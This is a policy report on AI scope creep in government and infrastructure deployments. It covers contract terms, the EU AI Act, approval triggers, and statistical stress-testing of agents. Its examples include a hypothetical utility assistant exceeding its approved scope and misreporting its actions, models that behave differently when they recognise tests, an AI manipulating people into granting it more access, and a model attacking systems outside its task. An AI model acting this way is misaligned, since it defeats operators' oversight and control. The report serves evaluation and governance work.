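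The Pentagon guidance is a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relays reporting by DefenseScoop, describes three attachments: a form for the office that needs the model to select the disclosures it wants, standard text for solicitations, and standard text for contracts. If an output appears to violate the principles, the department can send the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. MeriTalk reports that the department intends to treat these terms as material, which gives it grounds to act against a supplier that refuses to correct a violation. Offices may adapt the text to the complexity and risk of a purchase.

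If this text had been in the contract for the chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, somebody could have sent the supplier a notice about the false answer and waited three weeks for a reply. That might have helped to improve the model, but too late to affect the ship's case. If the chatbot had been right, the department would have had no grounds for complaint, even if nobody had ever approved the chatbot for assessing intelligence, because a model can be truthful and neutral in a task that nobody approved.

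Critics also doubt that a contract can define neutrality. GSA's final clause, issued on 28 September, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The Pentagon put the principles into its own templates three weeks after GSA issued the clause.

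### What governs national security systems

M-26-04, M-25-21 and M-25-22 all exclude national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow M-26-04 for those systems where practicable. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from M-25-22 and from the high-impact duties in M-25-21, whatever system they use. According to The Vanguard USA, DefenseScoop's report on the October guidance doesn't cover how the Pentagon treats national security systems.

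Federal law defines a national security system largely by its function. This includes systems used for intelligence work, weapons, command and control of forces, and other critical military missions, along with systems that handle classified information. Routine business applications, such as payroll, don't count as mission-critical.

A model that drafts procurement documents on an unclassified network is probably subject to the OMB memos. If an officer starts planning operations with it, lawyers may conclude that it has become part of a national security system and that the memos no longer apply. The duty to reassess the model would then lapse, even though this kind of change in purpose most needs a new assessment.

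A footnote in M-26-04 instead refers agencies to the policies that govern these systems. It names the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the intelligence community's Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, and any successors. The first two consist of principles and a plan for putting them into practice. The directive is stricter and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but a language model that summarises reports isn't a weapon, even if a commander uses the summaries to choose targets.

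The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their release, and its list of "blockers" to remove includes testing and security authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth's any-lawful-use instruction and the June 2026 presidential memo on changes to delivered models also apply. None of these requires an office to state what it will use a language model for.

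A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September covers the use of AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record which models and versions they used, that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that designated authorities must be able to audit the AI service. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* therefore slightly overstates the gap when it claims that general-purpose AI systems in the military are "currently not specifically regulated at all". The instruction shows that the department can write concrete rules for language models, but it has written nothing comparable for analysts or planners.

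### Europe: a new purpose can make an operator a provider

The EU's AI Act ties more of its duties to a system's "intended purpose" than any of the American rules do. It distinguishes between the provider, roughly the developer, and the deployer, roughly the operator. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For high-risk purposes, the provider must manage risks, document the system and have its conformity with the Act assessed before selling it.

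If an operator takes a system that wasn't high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use, Article 25 of the Act treats the operator as the provider, with all the provider's duties. The same happens if the operator substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

Suppose the water utility is in Portugal. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, but not explaining manuals. If the utility relied on the assistant to keep enough water in the tanks for fires, the assistant might well be a safety component, which would make the utility its provider. If the utility used the assistant only to cut its electricity bill, it would argue that the assistant has no safety function, and it might win. Article 25 doesn't cover a new purpose that isn't on the list, however far that purpose is from what the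 utility's director approved. The list also leaves out content moderation.

An operator that becomes a provider may also lack the information a provider needs. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over that information, but it can withhold its documentation if it clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer will include that statement in its terms. The utility would then have to produce a technical file for the authorities on a model whose internals it had never seen. In practice this could be the Act's most useful effect, because a manager who knows about it is likely to ask a lawyer before approving the new use.

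An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, begin in August 2028. Most of the duties an operator takes on by changing a system's purpose today therefore cannot be enforced yet, but the new use will probably still be running when they take effect.

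The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. A defence ministry's model therefore comes under the Act if the police borrow it, even briefly. The Act stops applying to a police model that moves permanently to the army. As in the United States, fewer of the general rules may apply when a system's new purpose is more dangerous.

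The United Kingdom has no general AI act, so utilities and platforms there answer to their existing regulators. The armed forces follow a Ministry of Defence policy, JSP 936. Lee (2026), in *Defence AI*, credits this policy with clear principles on human oversight, accountability and risk, but describes the oversight as fragmented and often tied to particular uses, with no single framework for approving models. Lee works for a company that sells security products, and he gives no cases. Tying oversight to a use isn't obviously a fault, because it means someone has written the use down. It becomes a problem when a model approved for one office is used in another, and neither office is responsible for the difference in use.

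### Three proposals that are not yet law

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, propose reviewing how a model is deployed to reduce the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Nobody yet understands well enough which of a model's abilities and tendencies would lead to this, so they focus on three things an operator can decide: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

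The deployment context is the model's use and its environment. The reviewer asks whether this context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Affordances are anything the model can use to affect the world, such as a connection to a scheduling program. The reviewer asks whether the task needs each affordance and what could result from every action it allows. Permissions are the authorisations to use them, which the reviewer limits under the principle of least privilege.

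At the water utility, this review would have worked better than M-25-21. Critical infrastructure is one of the high-stakes contexts that Stix and colleagues name, so a reviewer would have examined the assistant carefully even while it only explained manuals, and would have found that this task didn't require a connection to the scheduling program. Under the framework, the operator also weighs any loss of human oversight against the benefit of wider permissions, which would have applied when the utility let plans take effect without approval. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more access, but the utility's engineer requested the wider access without being manipulated.

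A review of this kind shows an operator what to look at but not how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) addresses the second question by going back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr separated the technical job of measuring a risk from the decision about how much of it to accept, which in a democracy isn't a technical one. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

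Khlaaf and West argue that no public body has set such a threshold for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own. These groups use safety engineering terms, such as "safety case", more loosely than engineers do, and cite a race with China to justify moving quickly. Khlaaf and West think this could leave American forces with unreliable systems that an adversary can exploit. They want military language models to meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence systems, and to comply with international humanitarian law.

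A harm threshold has an advantage over a statement of purpose because it accounts for how often a model is used. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one of every 100,000 decisions, and the operator accepts at most one such error a year. At 50,000 decisions a year, the expected number of errors is 0.5. If the office increases its use to 500,000 decisions a year for the same purpose, the expected number is 5, which is five times the limit even though the system's description has not changed.

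The proposal also depends on a recorded purpose. Khlaaf and West complain that people often can't specify what an AI system is for, and an engineer can't estimate the danger of a system that may be used for anything lawful. The proposal is harder to apply to a language model, which may be several steps away from any harm. Engineers can calculate the consequences of a cooling pump failure, but the effect of a misleading summary depends on who reads it and what else they know. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their argument is convincing for missile defence, but for sorting intelligence reports, a comparison with what analysts manage without the model still seems necessary.

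Forethought, a research organisation, is concerned with who would notice misuse. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024, but AI systems that replace them might not. Forethought wants Congress to put rules into statute because the executive can withdraw a directive at any time, and suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. Under its proposals, government agencies would log their AI use comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and the Government Accountability Office would gain the capacity to audit AI in national security.

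The logging proposal would do the most against scope creep, since it would show new uses whether or not anyone had reported them. Automatic flags would be less dependable because automated judges have an uneven record. Forethought also proposes training government models to follow the law, but this would do little against scope creep, since new uses such as planning pumps around the electricity tariff can be legal.

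### Cost, speed and secrecy

Contractors object mainly to the cost. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce compliance burdens. It also called some of the duties that contractors must pass on unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. GSA gave way on several points, and contractors now have to pass requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the broad wording of the Pentagon guidance could lead officials to apply it unevenly and deter smaller firms from bidding.

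These complaints are mostly about disclosures and supply chains. Writing down a purpose is almost no work for a supplier, but it can be a lot of work for an operator with many systems. Two-hour assessments of 100,000 of the agents on GenAI.mil would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year, and no department will do that. M-25-21 suggests approving closely related uses with similar risks together. An office could approve "agents that summarise unclassified documents and have no write access" once, and individually assess only agents that go beyond that description.

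The Pentagon's own objection is that assessment takes too long. A six-week assessment is incompatible with a 30-day target for new models, and delay does harm if the old model makes more mistakes than the new one. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the January strategy, answers that the strategy gives officials wide power to waive requirements just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depleting the staff who would have to use that power well. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a better model for the same task needs only a short retest within the 30 days, while a new task waits for full approval. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, and takes this seriously because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

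Rules that are hard to follow also cause delays. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers struggle to apply layers of AI guidance on top of ordinary procurement law, and particularly to work out when in a purchase to assess risk.

Secrecy is the hardest problem, because an intelligence agency can't publish the kind of inventory that can reveal new uses in a civilian agency. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, so the supplier can't see how its model is used either, and that legislators often lack access. Comprehensive logs would help, but they are sensitive too. An adversary who saw every question an agency's analysts asked about a shipping company would learn what the agency suspects. The logs would have to stay inside the agency, where a cleared inspector or committee could read them, and the public would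 have to rely on those few people to check them carefully.

### Contract terms that keep a scope in place

An operator can write better terms without waiting for legislation. The table applies six such terms to the water utility and gives the source of each. The numbers are examples. The American memos and the GSA clause bind federal agencies and their suppliers, so a utility would be adopting their terms voluntarily.

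| Term | What it would say | From existing rules | From proposals, or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The assistant explains equipment manuals; planning or changing pumping is excluded | M-25-21 (intended purpose, for high-impact uses); GSA clause ("contracted use case") | New: the list of excluded uses |
| Access list | Every system the assistant can reach, with reading and writing listed separately; anything not listed stays disconnected | No binding rule; the Five Eyes guidance recommends least privilege | Stix and colleagues: a review of affordances and permissions |
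| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, filter, system prompt or connector, and a right to return to the old version | GSA clause (notice of model changes); M-25-22 (notice of features and return to the old version, both optional) | New: the fixed period, and connectors |
| Logs | Who asked, what the model read and did, who approved it, and how long the proposal was open on the screen | GSA clause (summary of recorded steps, audit trail) | Forethought: logs as official records. New: review time |
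| Triggers for fresh approval | A new purpose, new write access, twice the original volume, half the original review time, or 12 months | M-25-21 (significant modification); AI Act, Article 25 (new high-risk purpose) | Khlaaf and West: a threshold for harm. New: the numerical triggers |
| Exit plan | The utility can suspend use at any time and take its data and logs with it; staff practise working without the assistant once a year | GSA clause (suspension, deletion of data); M-25-22 (portable data, criteria for ending use) | New: the yearly practice |

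The triggers have to measure change from the original approval. If use grows by 10% a month, a trigger set at 20% over the previous month will never go off, although use will have more than doubled by the eighth month. Reapproval every 12 months catches changes that nobody thought to set a trigger for, but only if the assistant stops working when the approval runs out, because otherwise people will renew it late or not at all.

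Operators should state in the contract who keeps the logs. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* notes that GSA's definition of "Data Outputs" leaves out metadata and logs, so a term that returns all Data Outputs to the customer might not cover the record of what the model did. Ending a contract can also be expensive. After a termination for cause, GSA caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, so if decommissioning cost $800,000, the agency would have to pay the other $300,000. An operator that hasn't budgeted for this may keep using a system it no longer trusts.

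A Pentagon office could use most of these terms despite the any-lawful-use instruction. Its contract with the developer would permit every lawful use, but the office would approve only one for its own staff, in writing. This would avoid a developer veto, which was the department's main concern, and still leave a document to compare later uses with.

The supplier usually can't see how the operator uses the model, so someone else has to make that comparison. M-25-21 already requires a reviewer from outside the development team for high-impact uses. That reviewer could also receive the approval, the access list and the logs, and report to someone above the manager who wants the new use.

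At the water utility, the access list would have stopped the supplier's default account, which could write when the list allowed only read access. The stated purpose would have covered the manager's tariff plans, and the review-time trigger would have gone off once checks fell below seven and a half minutes. None of the terms would have prevented the assistant from writing the schedule on the first night, but anyone who read the log the next morning would have seen it.

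## Stress-testing before deployment and after each change

An operator has to test a model to find out whether it keeps to the purpose stated in a contract. Some operators, such as American agencies with high-impact systems, have a legal duty to test before deployment. Scope creep is harder to test for than a single forbidden answer, because each step towards the failure may look acceptable. A stress test therefore has to run long enough, and under realistic enough conditions, for small steps to add up.

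### A test plan for gradual failure

The plan starts with the approved scope in writing. For the water utility's assistant, one sentence is enough: "The assistant explains equipment manuals to engineers." Testers can't score a session against that sentence alone, so they turn it into limits that two people reading the same log would apply the same way. The assistant never states which pump to run or when. It opens only the manuals and sends no commands to other programs. When someone asks about live operation, it refers them to the control room. A limit such as "the assistant acts responsibly" would not work, because two readers could disagree about whether a reply met it.

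Test sessions should be as long as real ones. If the longest conversation in a pilot had 60 messages, testers should also go to 60, and the software should end live sessions there. Some simulated users should be hostile, but since nobody in the utility's story meant any harm, most should resemble the staff, such as an engineer who wants to finish his shift or a manager who assumes that tariff planning is allowed.

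The testers also need realistic tools and data, in a copy of the system that can't reach the real pumps. The copy should include the supplier's default accounts, because testers who used a read-only account instead would not find out that the assistant could change schedules.

Testers then score every reply and action, and record the turn at which the first breach occurs. If they scored only the last reply, an assistant that wrote a schedule at message 40 and withdrew it at message 42 would pass. They should take the actions from the system's logs, because the assistant may misreport what it did. They should also count blocked attempts, because an assistant that tries and fails to change a schedule today may succeed once somebody gives its account more permissions.

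An assistant that refused everything would pass every test of these limits, so the test must also include legitimate requests. Some should come late in a long session, and some should be close to the limits, such as a question about how long a pump must rest between starts. If the assistant refuses 4 of 200 legitimate requests, the observed refusal rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 5%.

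The operator should set the pass mark before the first session, for example no breaches in 300 long sessions and at least 95% of legitimate questions answered. Otherwise, a manager who wants the assistant can see two breaches and decide that two is acceptable. A model that breaches its scope in 1% of sessions has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a breach. If the team makes only cosmetic changes and runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 40%. The team should therefore report every attempt and write new sessions for each one.

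### What a clean result rules out

A perfect score still leaves room for failures. Suppose the assistant breaches its scope in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

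If 300 test sessions produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but if it is 1%, an operator with 100,000 sessions a year would have 1,000 failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to published AI tests. A perfect result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 sessions, which at 40 replies each would mean scoring 12 million replies.

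Kaur considers such tests good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones, and argues that a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. In Kaur's example, which uses invented rates, a testing campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much, if an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. Operators rarely know how often a real testing team breaks safe and unsafe models, but they could estimate this by first giving the team several systems, some with planted faults and some without.

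A pass mark of zero failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% bound, passes 300 sessions only 55% of the time. To allow one failure and keep the same bound, an operator needs 473 sessions, and the same model then passes 76% of the time. The operator has to choose between these designs before seeing any results.

The 3/n rule assumes that the sessions are independent. If testers write ten scenarios and run each 30 times, they have 300 sessions but may have only ten independent results, and for ten the bound is 26%. Developers' published figures often don't make clear how many results are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several of these figures. One from OpenAI comes from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks, with 30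 attempts allowed on each. A 0% reported without a count may be rounded, since 4 failures in 1,000 round to zero.

The rule also assumes perfect scoring. If an automated judge catches only 69% of failures, the rate Meta published for Llama Guard 4, then 300 sessions without a detected failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1.4%.

The bound also does not cover sessions longer than those in the test, because replies can become less safe as a session goes on, as they did in the models that Salmani and Lewis tested. For example, 300 clean sessions of 20 replies contain 6,000 clean replies. Applying the rule to replies gives a bound of 0.05% per reply, which implies that a session of 100 replies would fail at most 4.9% of the time. That calculation assumes that the ninetieth reply is as safe as the tenth.

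### Attempts that build on one another

An agent may keep files, notes or access from earlier attempts, but the 3/n rule assumes that each session starts fresh. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much this matters for a harmful task with several steps. Suppose the task has four steps and each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps each completed step, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance is about 1.8%.

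The same test record can therefore support very different claims. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at each of the four steps, and it fails all 40 times. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if failures erase the agent's progress, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

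An operator can therefore get more assurance from the same test by clearing the agent's workspace after each failed attempt. But the calculation assumes that an agent in real use is never more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The operator can't use the test to check this assumption, which would be false if, for example, the agent had picked up a password the week before.

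### Who writes the test questions

People who build a system tend to test it with the kinds of request they had in mind when they built it. Patil (2026) gives an unusually frank example in *CivicShield*, which proposes a seven-layer set of filters for government chatbots. Patil simulated four of the layers on 716 hostile and 720 harmless scenarios, some from public test sets and some written by Patil. The table compares the filters' detection rates for hostile scenarios from the public sets HarmBench and JailbreakBench with their rates for Patil's own scenarios in the same styles.

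| Test set | Scenarios | Detected | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil's own, in the style of JailbreakBench | 20 | 70.0% | 48–86% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 47.0% | 38–57% |
| Patil's own, in the style of HarmBench | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| HarmBench | 416 | 71.2% | 67–75% |

Patil interprets the lower rates on the public sets as evidence that self-written tests make a system look better than it is. With only 20 scenarios in the first row, chance may explain part of the largest gap. The filters' design also explains a good deal, because the most important layer compares each message with examples that mainly concern hacking. That layer detected all ten JailbreakBench requests about hacking but only two of ten about harassment and two of ten about risky expert advice. Even 47% would be too optimistic for a benefits office, whose users are more likely to ask for advice than for malware.

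The system also raised false alarms on 13.8% of the harmless scenarios. Patil then changed it to block a request only when further evidence supported the first alarm, and otherwise to flag the request and let the chatbot answer. This cut wrongful blocks to 2.9%, but the system then blocked only 29.3% of the hostile scenarios and flagged another 43.6%. Those flags protect someone only if later checks work, and the simulation didn't include them.

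All the wrongful blocks were in the 150 long harmless conversations, where the rate was 14.0% both before and after the change. For an operator worried about scope creep in conversation, that figure is more relevant than the 2.9% average. Patil's system detected all 70 conversations in which a user moved gradually towards a harmful aim, but Patil wrote all 70. Because this is a simulation by one author with simplified layers, the rates don't predict how a finished product would perform. The comparison is still a good reason to have somebody outside the project write the test, and to report results separately for each kind of request and each length of conversation.

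### From wrong answers to permissions

Test results can also help an operator decide which permissions to remove. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a method for defence and intelligence agencies. An agency gives a model questions that resemble the agency's real work, looks at the wrong answers, and identifies the tools and permissions that the model would need to act on them. It then removes those that aren't needed to act on the right answers.

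In their example, a model helps an intelligence agency classify documents. It has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines are marked unclassified, secret or top secret, and others are unmarked. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. If the model marks every unmarked line top secret, it may classify harmless material too highly. If it marks them all unclassified, or includes them in the summary without a marking, it may show her top secret information. The model should propose a marking and a confidence level for each unmarked line, refer the proposals to a human classifier, leave those lines out of the summary and tell the analyst that it left them out.

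Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the model might have. Two of them, adding markings to the notes and summarising unmarked lines, aren't needed for the correct answer. Without these two, the model can still do its job but can't carry out the wrong answers.

The method is useful against scope creep because it can expose approved privileges that the task doesn't need. But Pistillo and colleagues give the example only as an illustration and did not score any model on it. A multiple-choice question also reveals only the mistakes its writer thought of. The restrictions may be difficult to enforce, too. Software can easily stop the model from editing a file, but the model has to read the unmarked lines to propose markings for them, and what it has read can influence its summary. The agency could use one session to propose markings and a separate one, which never receives the unmarked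 lines, to write the summary.

Agencies may soon need tests of this kind. In October, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was starting to use AI in its classification processes.

### Official test programmes

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a system to test new models as developers release them, against benchmarks for particular missions. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system has to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks, and let experts assess people alone, AI alone and the two together. Comparing these would help show whether analysts do better with a model than without one. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* calls the project Mystic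 Depot and reports that the benchmarks should cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, resist gaming and have clear scoring rules.

Both articles describe a request to industry, so they show what the government wanted to measure, not what it found. Most of the requirements concern how well a model performs a mission. To detect scope creep, the agencies would also need test sessions in which the model should stop.

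The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, announced its own platform in July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which helps because developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured scope more directly, by counting how often GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated systems outside its task. But no institute can test a particular utility's accounts, connectors and staff habits, so the utility has to test those itself.

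### Staged rollout and monitoring

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise operators to base test scenarios on realistic threats and to include unusual cases. They recommend testing an agent at several levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. Testers should collect several responses to the same request, since one response may not reveal everything the agent can do. The agencies also recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and trying out the agent in an isolated environment before deployment.

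The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results and that the tests capture only part of real conditions. They say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They therefore recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both in stages as evaluation results justify it, and reducing them again after failures.

A stage without breaches is evidence only of how the agent behaves with the access it had during that stage. Suppose the utility's assistant completes 3,000 sessions with read-only access and never breaches its scope. The upper bound on its breach rate with that access is 0.1%. Those sessions don't show what it would do with write access, so the count restarts at zero if the utility adds it.

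Monitoring after deployment can detect rare failures that a test would probably miss. If the failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of finding nothing, but 100,000 live sessions will contain about 100 failures, and a monitor that catches only half of them will find about 50. Because monitoring finds failures only after they happen, it suits mistakes that the operator can reverse. The agencies advise operators to monitor an agent's outputs, internal steps and changes to its privileges, and to compare its current goals with the approved ones. They also recommend using several independent monitors, reducing an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and keeping an earlier version that the operator can restore.

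### Why a pass expires

Replacing the model is the most obvious reason to discard old test results. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration to other models. Even if the analysts' tasks stayed the same, any earlier results on what Claude refused or got wrong would be poor evidence of how its replacements behave.

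Behaviour can also change when nobody has touched the model. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, describes a model as

P_θ(d | c),

the probability of a decision d given a context c. Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that the developer set in training. The context is everything the software puts in front of the model, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories. Testers can try only some contexts. If c changes after the test, the decisions can change while θ stays the same.

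If the water utility turns on a memory feature, scope creep that used to end when someone closed the conversation can carry over to the next shift. Suppose that after a long night, the assistant stores the note "night shift wants a complete pumping schedule". When the next engineer opens a new conversation and asks a question about pumps, the software adds the note to the context, and he gets a schedule in the first reply.

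Qiu warns that false summaries in memory can spread errors across sessions, and that repeated updates can shift what a system refuses. *Context Scaling* is a position paper without an experiment, so it gives no rates for either effect. It recommends saving versions of both the memory and the model, testing behaviour after updates, and being able to restore each separately. Restoring last month's model won't help the utility if the note about the night shift is still in memory.

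A new tool can make the same answer more dangerous. Once the assistant has write access, it can carry out "Start pump 2 at midnight" instead of only advising it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, and Pistillo and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of benchmarks.

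As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 90% of test sessions as tests and never breaches its scope in those, but breaches it in 5% of the sessions it treats as real work. Its breach rate in testing is then 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 300 sessions without a breach. If it treats all live sessions as real work, there will be about 5,000 breaches in 100,000 sessions, five times the 1,000 implied by the 3/n bound. If the model recognised every test session, no number of clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in real work.

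A model is less likely to recognise a test that resembles real use. An operator can replay past work sessions in an isolated copy with the real documents and tools. It can also vary the timing of tests, as the agencies suggest, and mix test requests into ordinary work where they can do no harm. It should then compare the breach rates in tests and in live use. If people find breaches in 2% of a random sample of live sessions but only 0.3% of test sessions, either the model recognises the test or the test isn't realistic enough. In both cases, the operator should stop relying on the passing test result.

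Operators can't rule out scope creep by testing, so they should also use limits that hold however the model behaves, such as narrow privileges.

### Which changes call for a new test

Repeating every test after every edit would be wasteful, and staff would soon find ways around the rule. For a system like the utility's, the table lists suggested retests, full or partial, for each kind of change. A full retest repeats the whole plan, while a partial retest covers the sessions the change could affect and a fixed core of older ones.

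| Change | Retest | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| New model, new version or further training | Full | Everything, including refusals of legitimate requests |
| New purpose | Full, after a new approval | Limits rewritten for the new purpose |
| New write access, or a tool that can act | Full | Every action the account permits, including those nobody intends to use |
| Memory turned on for the first time | Full | Series of sessions that share one memory |
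| Less human review | Full | Errors that would now take effect without a check |
| New read-only source | Partial | Sessions that use the source, and combinations with older sources |
| Edited system prompt or filter, same scope | Partial | Limits near the edit, and legitimate requests |
| Longer sessions | Partial | Only sessions of the new length |
| Accumulated memory | Partial, on a schedule | A copy of the current memory, with the core sessions |
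| Breach in live use | Partial, then full if the cause is unclear | Sessions similar to the one that failed |

For a partial retest, such as one after a change in moderation rules, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that run computer networks, uses this design, replaying the same faults under different conditions and examining the cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose a utility runs both versions on 300 scenarios, and 2 fail only with the old version and 12 only with the new one. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Comparing the two failure totals without matching the scenarios would give weaker evidence of a difference.

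After five partial retests, or after a year, the operator should run a full test against the scope it originally approved, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

A full retest may take less time than people expect. If 300 sessions contain 40 replies each, and an automated judge wrongly flags 11% of safe replies, people will have about 1,320 false alarms to read. At a minute each, that is 22 hours of work, which would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new models into use.
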